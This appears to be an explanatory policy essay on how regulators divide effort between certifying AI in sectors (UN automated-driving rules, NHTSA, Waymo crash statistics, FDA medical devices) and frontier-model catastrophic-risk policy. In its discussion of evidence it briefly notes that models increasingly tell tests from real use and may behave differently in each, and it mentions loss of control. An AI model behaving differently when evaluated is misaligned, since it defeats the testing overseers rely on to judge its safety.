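# How regulators should divide attention between certifying AI in particular sectors and preventing catastrophic AI risk

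## What sector certification and catastrophic-risk policy each do

Governments have limited money, few experts and little legislative time for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). A government with more of these resources could strengthen the authorities that certify AI in particular products, such as driverless cars, diagnostic software and aircraft systems. It could instead use them to address catastrophic risk, the chance that a single event or process causes very large loss of life or damage. Laws set different thresholds for "very large". Work on catastrophic risk concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other firms build it into their own products.

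Most governments do some sector certification and some catastrophic-risk policy, and a few activities, such as collecting reports of failures, serve both purposes.

### How certification works

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body it recognises, that a product or its maker meets set safety requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) describe the general sequence in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency. Someone sets requirements, an assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and a reviewer decides whether the evidence is good enough. The certifier then issues a statement that the product conforms, and later checks establish whether it still does.

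To certify a driverless shuttle bus, its maker first defines the intended use and operating conditions, such as a particular route, set hours, a top speed and no snow. Every later test refers to that definition, and the certificate doesn't apply outside it. The next step is to set an acceptable level of risk. Risk can't be reduced to zero, so the obvious benchmark for vehicles is human driving. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, gives the US rate for human driving as about one death per 100 million vehicle miles.

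The maker then gathers evidence before sale that the product meets the requirement, which can be a performance standard or a design standard. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the maker, while a design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible, because design standards can shut out better products. They also warn against requirements that miss the hazard. For example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord gives no assurance about its heating element.

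Somebody must then decide whether the product may go on sale. In the European Union, an authority verifies that a vehicle complies before anyone may market it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the regulator checks afterwards. The manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in making the declaration, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) approves nothing in advance, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968.

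The last steps are post-market monitoring and recall. Post-market monitoring means collecting data on failures and performance once the product is in use. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the agency and the owners, and provide a remedy. If it fails to notify them, it can face civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation.

According to Carnahan and Phelps, a maker's own word can be enough when the consequences of a faulty product are low, the penalties for selling one are suitable, or there is a working way to get it off the market. The consequences of a faulty car are plainly not low, and the American system for cars relies instead on penalties and recalls.

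A safety case can tie all these steps together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. An invented one for the shuttle, cut to two lines, might read:

- Claim: the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers around the hospital grounds in daylight at up to 20 km/h.
- Support: at that speed it stops short of a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead, as 4,000 braking trials showed, and a light sensor disables it at dusk.

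*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It stresses that engineers build a safety case from the start of development and maintain it until the system is decommissioned. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of design decisions made over years, and firing birds into it is one step in showing that it is safe. The paper criticizes frontier AI researchers for borrowing the name but keeping mostly the final stage, an argument at release that testing found nothing dangerous. That description seems fair, but the older practice assumes that engineers know which design decisions make a system safe. Much less is known about this for frontier models, so building their safety cases from the start of development may be harder than the criticism suggests.

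### What catastrophic-risk policy consists of

The fullest list of tools is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It begins with testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge or skills that would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Some evaluators use fixed sets of questions, and others use red-teaming, in which people search by hand for harmful behaviour and for ways around the safeguards.

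Developers use the results to apply their safety frameworks, which state what each company will do as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice produce a biological weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. In 2025 several developers added such safeguards because they could not rule the capability out. They acted without any demonstrated harm, which is unusual by the standards of product safety.

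Nobody outside the company had to agree with the threshold. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision about how much risk to accept before release. This is looser than the American rules for cars, under which the manufacturer certifies its own product, but against a standard the government wrote.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes incident reporting as a way to limit further harm and expose weak controls after an incident, not to prevent the initial hazard. Reporting should cover near-misses and security breaches as well as accidents. The duty to report still varies considerably between jurisdictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites aircraft manufacturers as an example of competitors that pool their accident data.

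The rest is research funding and emergency preparation. Governments pay for research into better tests and safeguards, partly because developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. They also prepare for biological, chemical and cyber attacks that AI makes easier, both by addressing the supply chains for dangerous materials and by planning how to respond. Some of these measures don't involve AI models. Controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack, for example, would also hinder an attacker who had no AI. This makes preparation a comparatively safe investment for a government unsure how large the AI risk is.

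### Four points of difference

Certification regulates a particular use of AI, while much of catastrophic-risk policy regulates the model itself. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a system has one task, an evaluator knows what to measure, can define the range of situations the system will face, and can expect another evaluator to get the same result. None of this is true of a general-purpose model, which may screen job applicants, write children's stories and debug code. A rule covering all of these uses has to leave out the details that make each one risky. That leaves technical criteria, such as the computing power used in training, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

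Wang and colleagues would therefore regulate uses and adopt model-level rules only as a last resort. Such rules would have to meet three conditions: rules on use are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary harms but weaker for catastrophic ones, because a person who makes a pathogen with a model's help is not operating in a licensed sector, so there is no use for a sector regulator to certify. Their exception for model-level rules covers much of this gap, so the remaining disagreement is about how plausible the risk is.

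Plausibility is hard to settle because the evidence differs so much. Product regulators learn from many small accidents, and the statistics are manageable. If a fleet has driven N miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3/N. To show that it matches the human figure of one death per 100 million miles, it would need about 300 million miles without a death. That is a great deal of driving, but a large fleet can do it, and injuries and near-misses give earlier signals if anyone collects them. (The National Science and Technology Council complained in 2016 that the car industry, unlike aviation, had no system for sharing such data.)

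The same reasoning yields almost nothing about catastrophe. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the four years since have passed without such a disaster. If the chance each year were a constant p, the probability of four clean years would be (1 − p)⁴, which falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 53%. The clean record alone therefore excludes only extremely high estimates, though it doesn't support high estimates either. The case for catastrophic-risk policy has to rest on other evidence, which Bengio and colleagues describe as uneven. The evidence is solid for cyberattacks, which criminals and state-linked groups already carry out with AI, but for dangers that future capabilities may bring, it depends on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Testing is also less reliable because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Bengio and colleagues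 call the result an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

The two approaches also protect different victims. Faulty products hurt passengers, patients and bystanders. They or their families usually know which product was involved and can complain, sue or buy something else, which helps the regulator. In a catastrophe, most victims would have had no dealings with the developer, many might live in other countries, and the damage could exceed anything the company could pay. Liability law is a weak substitute for regulation here, because it usually requires that the maker could have foreseen the harm. Wang and colleagues observe that courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise over the phone. Victims of faulty products matter no less. They exist now, and a regulator can often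 count them, which no one can do for the victims of an event that may never happen.

Recalling a defective car cannot undo deaths, but it can prevent further crashes. Similarly, a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw access to it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, is even harder to correct, because the term refers to cases with no clear path to regaining control.

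Carnahan and Phelps wrote about ordinary products, but their considerations for trusting a maker's declaration are useful here too. If an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, the consequences are severe, the model cannot be recalled, and any fine would be small compared with the loss. By these criteria, the developer's own declaration should not be enough, though outside bodies may not yet know enough to do better.

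### The "long-term" label and the 2016 report

For years people on both sides called the fear of AI catastrophe a "long-term" concern. The label was apt in October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council published its report on AI policy. In the Council's view, long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that machines matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks would not arrive "for at least decades". (A footnote gave the spread of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away.)

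It favoured sector-specific rules for the AI of the day. Where a risk fell under an existing regime, such as vehicle safety, officials should first ask whether the rules already covered it or needed adapting. Most respondents to the government's call for comments agreed, and thought broad regulation of AI research or practice inadvisable.

Despite the phrase "little impact," the Council wanted research on longer-term capabilities and thought it prudent to give "some attention" to harmful superintelligence. Its main argument was that the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible would also build the capacity to handle worse ones. That was reasonable in 2016, when hiring experts and funding research served both purposes and there was little else to fund.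 The argument is weaker now because a team that tests whether models can help with pathogens does nothing to certify braking software, and a government has to decide whether to pay for that team.

Estimates of when the long-term risks will arrive have also changed. In HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, a commentator accepted the Council's logic but doubted its assumption that the long-term concerns were long-term. By July 2025 that doubt was common in the industry. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reported a consensus among AI firms that general intelligence would arrive "by 2030, or sooner". It disagreed, citing a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It urged policymakers to give most of their time and energy to more urgent harms.

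Part of that case relied on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near conducting AI research, but by late 2026 they were doing a growing share of it at the leading laboratories. The argument from scarcity does not depend on that claim. Someone who expects very capable AI within five years may still think a catastrophe improbable and prefer to spend on injuries that are already happening.

"Long-term" also conflates how soon a harm might come with how bad it would be. The Council had superintelligence in mind, but policymakers are now just as concerned about people misusing existing models. "Catastrophic" describes how severe a harm would be without implying when it might happen.

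### Money, staff and attention

Budgets are the simplest of the three scarce resources. A million dollars spent on reviewers of medical software is not available for testing frontier models. But certification can move some of its costs out of the government's budget. Carnahan and Phelps note that the US government's ENERGY STAR label for efficient appliances relies on independent private certifiers. Under self-certification, the maker is responsible for showing that its product complies.

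Skilled staff are harder to find, and more funding does not produce them quickly. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council told agencies that they needed in-house technical experts, including at senior level, at every stage of rulemaking. Sector certification and catastrophic-risk work require only some of the same skills. Someone who understands how machine-learning systems fail could be useful to a vehicle regulator or to a team testing frontier models, but knowledge of crash investigation or virology does not transfer. The two kinds of work compete for people with the shared skills in the short run, though training more of them would help both over a decade.

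Political attention means legislative time, ministers' interest and news coverage. It can shift within months. Brookings described international AI meetings that focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, and a Paris summit in February 2025 where policymakers turned away from existential risk. The distraction hypothesis is that concern about AI catastrophe reduces attention to the harms AI causes now. But attention to one kind of harm need not reduce attention to another, because a scandal over one can make legislators more willing to regulate AI in general. Evidence that the two concerns compete for headlines would also not show that they compete for inspectors, since passing a law on frontier models does not by itself provide people able to enforce it.

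## Driverless cars: UN approval rules and the American record

Cars suit certification because accident statistics are plentiful, human drivers provide a benchmark and regulators have decades of practice. But under the older rules, vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and lamps, while a licensing office tests the driver. In a driverless car the driver is software, and until recently there was no agreed international procedure for deciding whether it drives well enough.

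The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for such software on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they would still apply to vehicles without a driver's controls.

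### What the manufacturer has to show

The two sets of rules share their technical content. They apply to automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all of the driving within stated conditions. They cover both robotaxis with nobody at the wheel and cars that drive themselves on a motorway but hand control back to a person elsewhere. They do not cover adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

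Besides defining the system's operating conditions, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development through the years after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, is the fullest account of the draft and describes periodic independent audits of these procedures, both internal and external. The auditors examine the company more than the car, which makes sense because the car's software keeps changing, and an authority that had studied only one version would know little about the next.

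The central document is the safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that the system is free from "unreasonable risk". An authority reviews the argument and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. The rules also set requirements for the driving itself, but in general terms and without numerical thresholds. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system must try to make it less severe. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

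The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. In simulation, engineers can have a child step out from behind a van ten thousand times, at different speeds and in different light, which would be impossible on a street. But if the model leaves out camera glare, success in simulated sunsets is little evidence that the car is safe in real ones. The rules therefore require proof that the simulation is credible. An amendment of June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the manufacturer to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Track tests can then check the simulation against a real car, and road trials expose the car to events that nobody thought to include in the tests. The authority also audits the manufacturer's list of scenarios to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

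After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor its performance, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a data recorder for this purpose. According to a May 2026 list on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafters had yet to settle how in-service monitoring would work in practice and how to treat software updates.

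The required level of safety is that of a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics mix all these drivers together and no government publishes a separate rate for the careful ones. Britain proposed in May 2026 that each manufacturer should explain how it has worked out the level and applied it. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could compare its system with a reference driver or start from a description of good driving behaviour, so two manufacturers could use different methods to show that they meet the same standard.

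That flexibility makes sense, because a fixed test for a shuttle on a hospital campus would be useless for a lorry on a motorway. But it relies heavily on the reviewer's skill, and an authority with few software engineers will struggle to reject a bad safety case that is long and well written. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). The rules are too new to have a record of their own.

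### Two legal forms for the same rules

Two instruments exist because countries disagree about who should decide whether a car may go on sale. The first, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 treaty used by the European Union, Japan and South Korea, among others. The regulation binds the countries that apply it. An authority approves the car before sale, and the other participating countries recognise the approval.

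Recognition saves much expert time, since one authority does the work for many. It also makes each country dependent on the strictness of the others. At a January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities would apply to a country that merely receives an approved car. Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer could presumably look for the least demanding authority. The drafters put a review of the recognition provisions on the same list of later work.

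The second instrument, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides through its own procedures whether to adopt it. A designated assessor can review the safety case in place of an approval authority, so countries that rely on self-certification can also use it. China's representative described national rules based on the draft, with more detailed provisions added. The United States has only a slight obligation under the treaty. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members are expected to begin a process for incorporating some or all of the regulation, and a member that finds it can't do so explains why in writing.

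The American government supported the UN rules, but Sidley's lawyers thought that the United States "almost certainly" would not copy the text into its own regulations. This is probably in large part because American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so that a manufacturer can run a test and know whether its car complies. Two competent engineers could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, which makes the UN rules hard to enact under American law.

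### Pedals, exemptions and the promised competency standards

No federal official had to approve the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses modified ordinary cars that still have steering wheels and pedals. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* points out that such cars can meet the existing standards, so the company needs no exemption. Waymo was running more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities.

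Zoox, a rival whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, did need permission. Its exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under an "enhanced, adaptable oversight structure", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Because the federal standards regulate equipment and include no test of driving ability, a company that removes unused pedals comes under closer federal supervision than one that keeps them.

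NHTSA wants to remove the anomaly by changing the equipment rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that people will never drive. It had already proposed similar changes for windscreen wipers, gear-shift displays and tyre labels, and mirrors are on its list. The brake proposal keeps the same stopping distances, but for a car without a pedal the measurement would start when the software sends the braking command. The parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle on a 20 percent slope for five minutes. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's account, adds the safety argument that a passenger could press a working pedal by accident and interfere with the driving system.

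All this seems sensible, but the brake test covers only how a car responds to a command to stop. A car could pass and still hit a pedestrian its software never noticed. NHTSA acknowledges this gap. It describes the change as ensuring that vehicles can stop "when commanded", and in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* it promises separate requirements for driving in real traffic.

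Those requirements are the main promise of the government's national strategy for automated vehicles, published on 3 September 2026. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* calls them "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". They are still some way off. The strategy creates no binding obligations, according to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026), and the agency was still preparing an advance notice, which asks for comments before a rule is proposed. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in July that he aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He wants a list of "behavioral competencies" with a test for each, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A three-year, $5 million consortium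 is to gather the data.

Objective tests have two advantages over safety cases. A manufacturer knows in advance what will satisfy the regulator, and a small company faces the same tests as a large one. But developers can tune software to a published list. A system that handles forty scripted manoeuvres may fail on one that isn't listed, which is why the UN rules cover the whole development process. A sensible regime might use both, with fixed tests as a minimum and a safety case for everything they leave out.

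The United States did consider an approach closer to the UN's. Under a voluntary programme called AV STEP, companies would have reported more data and gone through independent assessment in exchange for possible exemptions from the equipment rules. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected hardly anyone to join. A company whose cars had pedals had little reason to take part, since it could already operate at any scale without the programme. Carmakers had objected to the reporting burden, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted participation to be compulsory.

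Federal regulators therefore supervise the driving itself after deployment, through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. How well this works depends on how quickly they can tell from the accident record that a system is faulty, or that it is safe.

### How much driving proves safety

Let R be the probability of a death in one mile of driving, and suppose that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving N miles without a death is (1 − R)^N, which for a very small R is almost exactly e^(−RN). Now set R to the human rate. If a driverless car were no safer than that, a long run without a death would be unlikely, and at some length it becomes too unlikely to believe. To be confident at level C that the car is safer, one needs e^(−RN) to fall to 1 − C. Solving for N gives

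N = −ln(1 − C) / R

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/N rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3 is approximately −ln(0.05), which corresponds to 95% confidence, and N comes to about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that nobody could prove safety by test driving before sale. Companies later began carrying paying passengers, and the miles accumulated much faster.

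By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is very close to the figure in the formula. Human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the record could have been luck, since a system only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5.2% chance of matching it.

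And the record isn't free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a group of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo did nothing wrong. But the national rate counts every death whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to count this one as well. The calculation then changes. One looks for the distance over which human-level driving would produce one death or none only 5% of the time, and it is about 435 million miles. With two deaths it is about 578 million. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show that its cars are less deadly than human drivers, though nothing in these numbers suggests that they are more so. (The national rate is itself a rough benchmark here, because it includes rural roads where Waymo doesn't go.)

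Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can be measured sooner. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 1,026 expected crashes and 185 actual ones. Chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 79% to 85%. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the company reports 95% fewer, or 55 crashes avoided, which implies only about three actual crashes against 58 expected. Even with so few crashes, the range from chance alone is about 85% to 99%.

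The main doubt about the injury figures is therefore whether the comparison is fair, rather than whether the result is due to chance, because Waymo both drives the cars and publishes the analysis. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same cities and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people, or 68% fewer, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These were crashes serious enough to report to the police, a broader category than injuries, so the 68% and 82% figures don't conflict. The combined average hides an exception in Austin, where Waymo's rate was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less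 Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Others are more cautious. The motoring journalist Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Quartz also reported that the research behind Waymo's figures, including work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, had passed peer review.

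On balance, the evidence is good that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the city streets where they operate. The UN rules set a higher standard, a "competent and careful" driver, which excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who are included in the average. A reduction of 82% may be large enough to meet that standard too, but Waymo's comparison doesn't test this. The record also doesn't apply to another company's software, and may not apply to the next version of Waymo's own. The evidence became available only after the cars had driven 271 million miles on public roads. A regulator who wants assurance on the first day has to rely on simulation, track tests and safety cases, despite their weaknesses.

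### Freeways, fire engines and school buses

Cars with a good average safety record can still behave badly in particular situations. By July 2026 Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. It later resumed freeway service, but on 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. The company said no collisions or injuries had resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of November it had issued two more safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues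 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Roadworks on a freeway are a highly foreseeable hazard. An approval authority working under the UN rules would have had an obvious reason to ask about them before the service began, though nobody can know whether it would have asked or recognised a bad answer. The second episode also suggests that the first remedy was too narrow. Waymo's injury statistics were little help in predicting either episode. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page used a human benchmark from surface streets, so outperforming it was weak evidence of safety on freeways.

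Crash data miss some harms. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, a patient several streets away may suffer even though there was no collision. In July Morrison told driverless-car companies to stop their vehicles from interfering with emergency crews, who, he said, are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". Waymo's cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Such failures are usually harmless, but a regulator who waits for an injury learns about the problem too late.

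These incidents also matter for a statistical reason. The formula for failure-free miles treats each mile as independent, but cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, as several did in November. A fault in an update could reach thousands of vehicles overnight. This is the closest that driverless cars come to catastrophic risk. The risk is still fairly well contained, because the operator can halt its fleet within hours and the number of cars on the road limits the damage.

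California was able to act in November because federal policy leaves licensing, registration and traffic law to the states. It could bar the cars from freeways and leave the rest of the service running, a more precise remedy than ordering every car off the road. Fischer notes that the September strategy keeps this division, and that the federal government regards a traffic violation by a driverless car as possible evidence of a safety defect. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. There is a reasonable case for it, since a company can't easily build one car for fifty sets of rules. But if Congress removed the states' powers before the competency standards were in force, it would remove the check that worked in November with nothing ready to replace it.

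### Fewer staff and overdue rules

The agency that would have to write and enforce those standards has been shrinking. NHTSA reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, down 30% from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). The administration asked for $1.6 billion for the agency in 2026, a cut of 6.8%, and Congress gave it $23 million less than that.

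NHTSA was already behind when it had more staff. Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered 22 rules and 19 reports. By 2022 the agency had finished all the reports but only six of the rules, all of them late. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) counts 38 completed rules out of the 57 required by laws passed in 2012, 2015 and 2021. Twelve of the 19 outstanding rules date from the 2012 and 2015 laws.

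Many of these rules cover ordinary engineering and are much easier to write than a test of whether software can drive competently. One would require cars with keyless ignition to shut off after idling for a set time, because a car left running in a garage can fill a house with carbon monoxide. Congress ordered the rule in 2021. The agency was still doing preliminary research at the end of 2024, and Senator Markey's office (2025) complained that a proposal planned for the following summer had not appeared.

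A lack of money partly explains the delays. NHTSA completed 37 final rules in the three years to December 2024 and partly credited extra resources from the 2021 law. Several members of Congress have also blamed the delays on a lack of resources. But GAO, the government's auditor, found a management problem too. NHTSA consistently followed good scheduling practice only when reviewing a draft, not in earlier stages such as arranging the research the draft depends on. New staff would help less if this problem weren't fixed.

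The work on driverless cars adds to the queue. Repealing a requirement generally takes the same steps as creating one: a published proposal, a comment period and a final rule. Fischer lists 11 vehicle standards that the agency is revising or plans to revise for cars without human drivers. The officials doing this work are not available to write the competency standards, so even within one sector regulator, removing obstacles to a technology competes for staff with checking that it is safe. The administration chose to remove obstacles first. That is defensible for brake pedals, which do little for safety in a car without a driver, but it means that driverless fleets will grow for some years before any federal test of their driving exists.

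The agency would still be short of qualified staff if it adopted the UN method. It wouldn't have to invent a test for every manoeuvre, because the manufacturer has to supply the argument and evidence that the car is safe. But it would need people who understand simulation and machine learning well enough to find weak steps in that argument, and the companies it regulates are trying to hire the same people.

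## AI medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration

American carmakers certify their own products, but the maker of a medical device that carries more than slight risk usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA therefore has a long record of judging AI products in advance. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Most of them help radiologists, for example by outlining an organ on a scan or flagging a possible bleed in the brain so that somebody looks at it sooner.

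### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for devices that pose a substantial risk of injury or illness. The maker must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. De Novo review is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no counterpart on the market. It also requires the maker to provide its own evidence, and makers of later devices can then use the reviewed device as a point of comparison.

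The third route, named 510(k) after a section of the statute, sets an easier test. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Of these, 668 took the 510(k) route, 20 went through De Novo and three through premarket approval. The 510(k) route is so common partly because most of this software carries moderate risk, since a doctor usually looks at the same scan. It is also cheaper, because it doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device. Predicates, the existing devices to which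 a new one is compared, are also easy to find, and about a third of the AI devices on this route trace back to devices with no AI in them.

### How a chain of equivalence carries weak evidence forward

Suppose a program finds 90 of every 100 tumours in a set of old scans. Reviewers accept a second program as equivalent if it does no more than two percentage points worse, a reasonable allowance for chance. The second finds 88. A third, with the second as its predicate, finds 86, and by the sixth the figure is 80. Each later program passed its comparison with the one before, but nobody compared the sixth with the first. Such a steady decline is unlikely because makers usually try to improve on their predecessors, but the procedure does little to prevent it.

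A more common problem is that missing evidence is never supplied. If nobody tested whether the first program helped patients live longer, showing that the second resembles it can't answer the question. If later programs are cleared by the same kind of comparison, the question is still unanswered at the sixth, after years of sales. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that evidence gaps spread this way from one generation of AI devices to the next.

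Whether accuracy is enough to evaluate a device depends on what the device does. It may be enough for software that measures the volume of a heart chamber, because doctors already know what to do with the measurement. But if software decides which patients a doctor sees first, its accuracy on old scans is only a small part of what regulators need to know.

### Updating a device after clearance

Makers of machine-learning software want to retrain it as new data arrive, and a new submission to the FDA for every version would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA agree to certain changes in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and how those changes would affect the device's risks.

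The maker of a program that finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it every year on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many nodules as the current one on a fixed test set, with no more false alarms. The maker can release a version that passes to hospitals immediately, but a version that also looks for broken ribs falls outside the plan and needs a new submission to the FDA.

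The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA has also limited how much the plans can add to the chain problem. If a predicate had a plan, a new device must match the predicate as it was before the planned changes, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared that version. This approach works well for changes that the maker controls and can foresee.

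### Many accuracy studies, few patient outcomes

Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They checked the FDA's summary pages for links to registered trials and searched the medical literature. They could link only 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Three devices (0.2% of the total) had a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for such outcomes, and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. Radiology had three trials for 1,059 devices.

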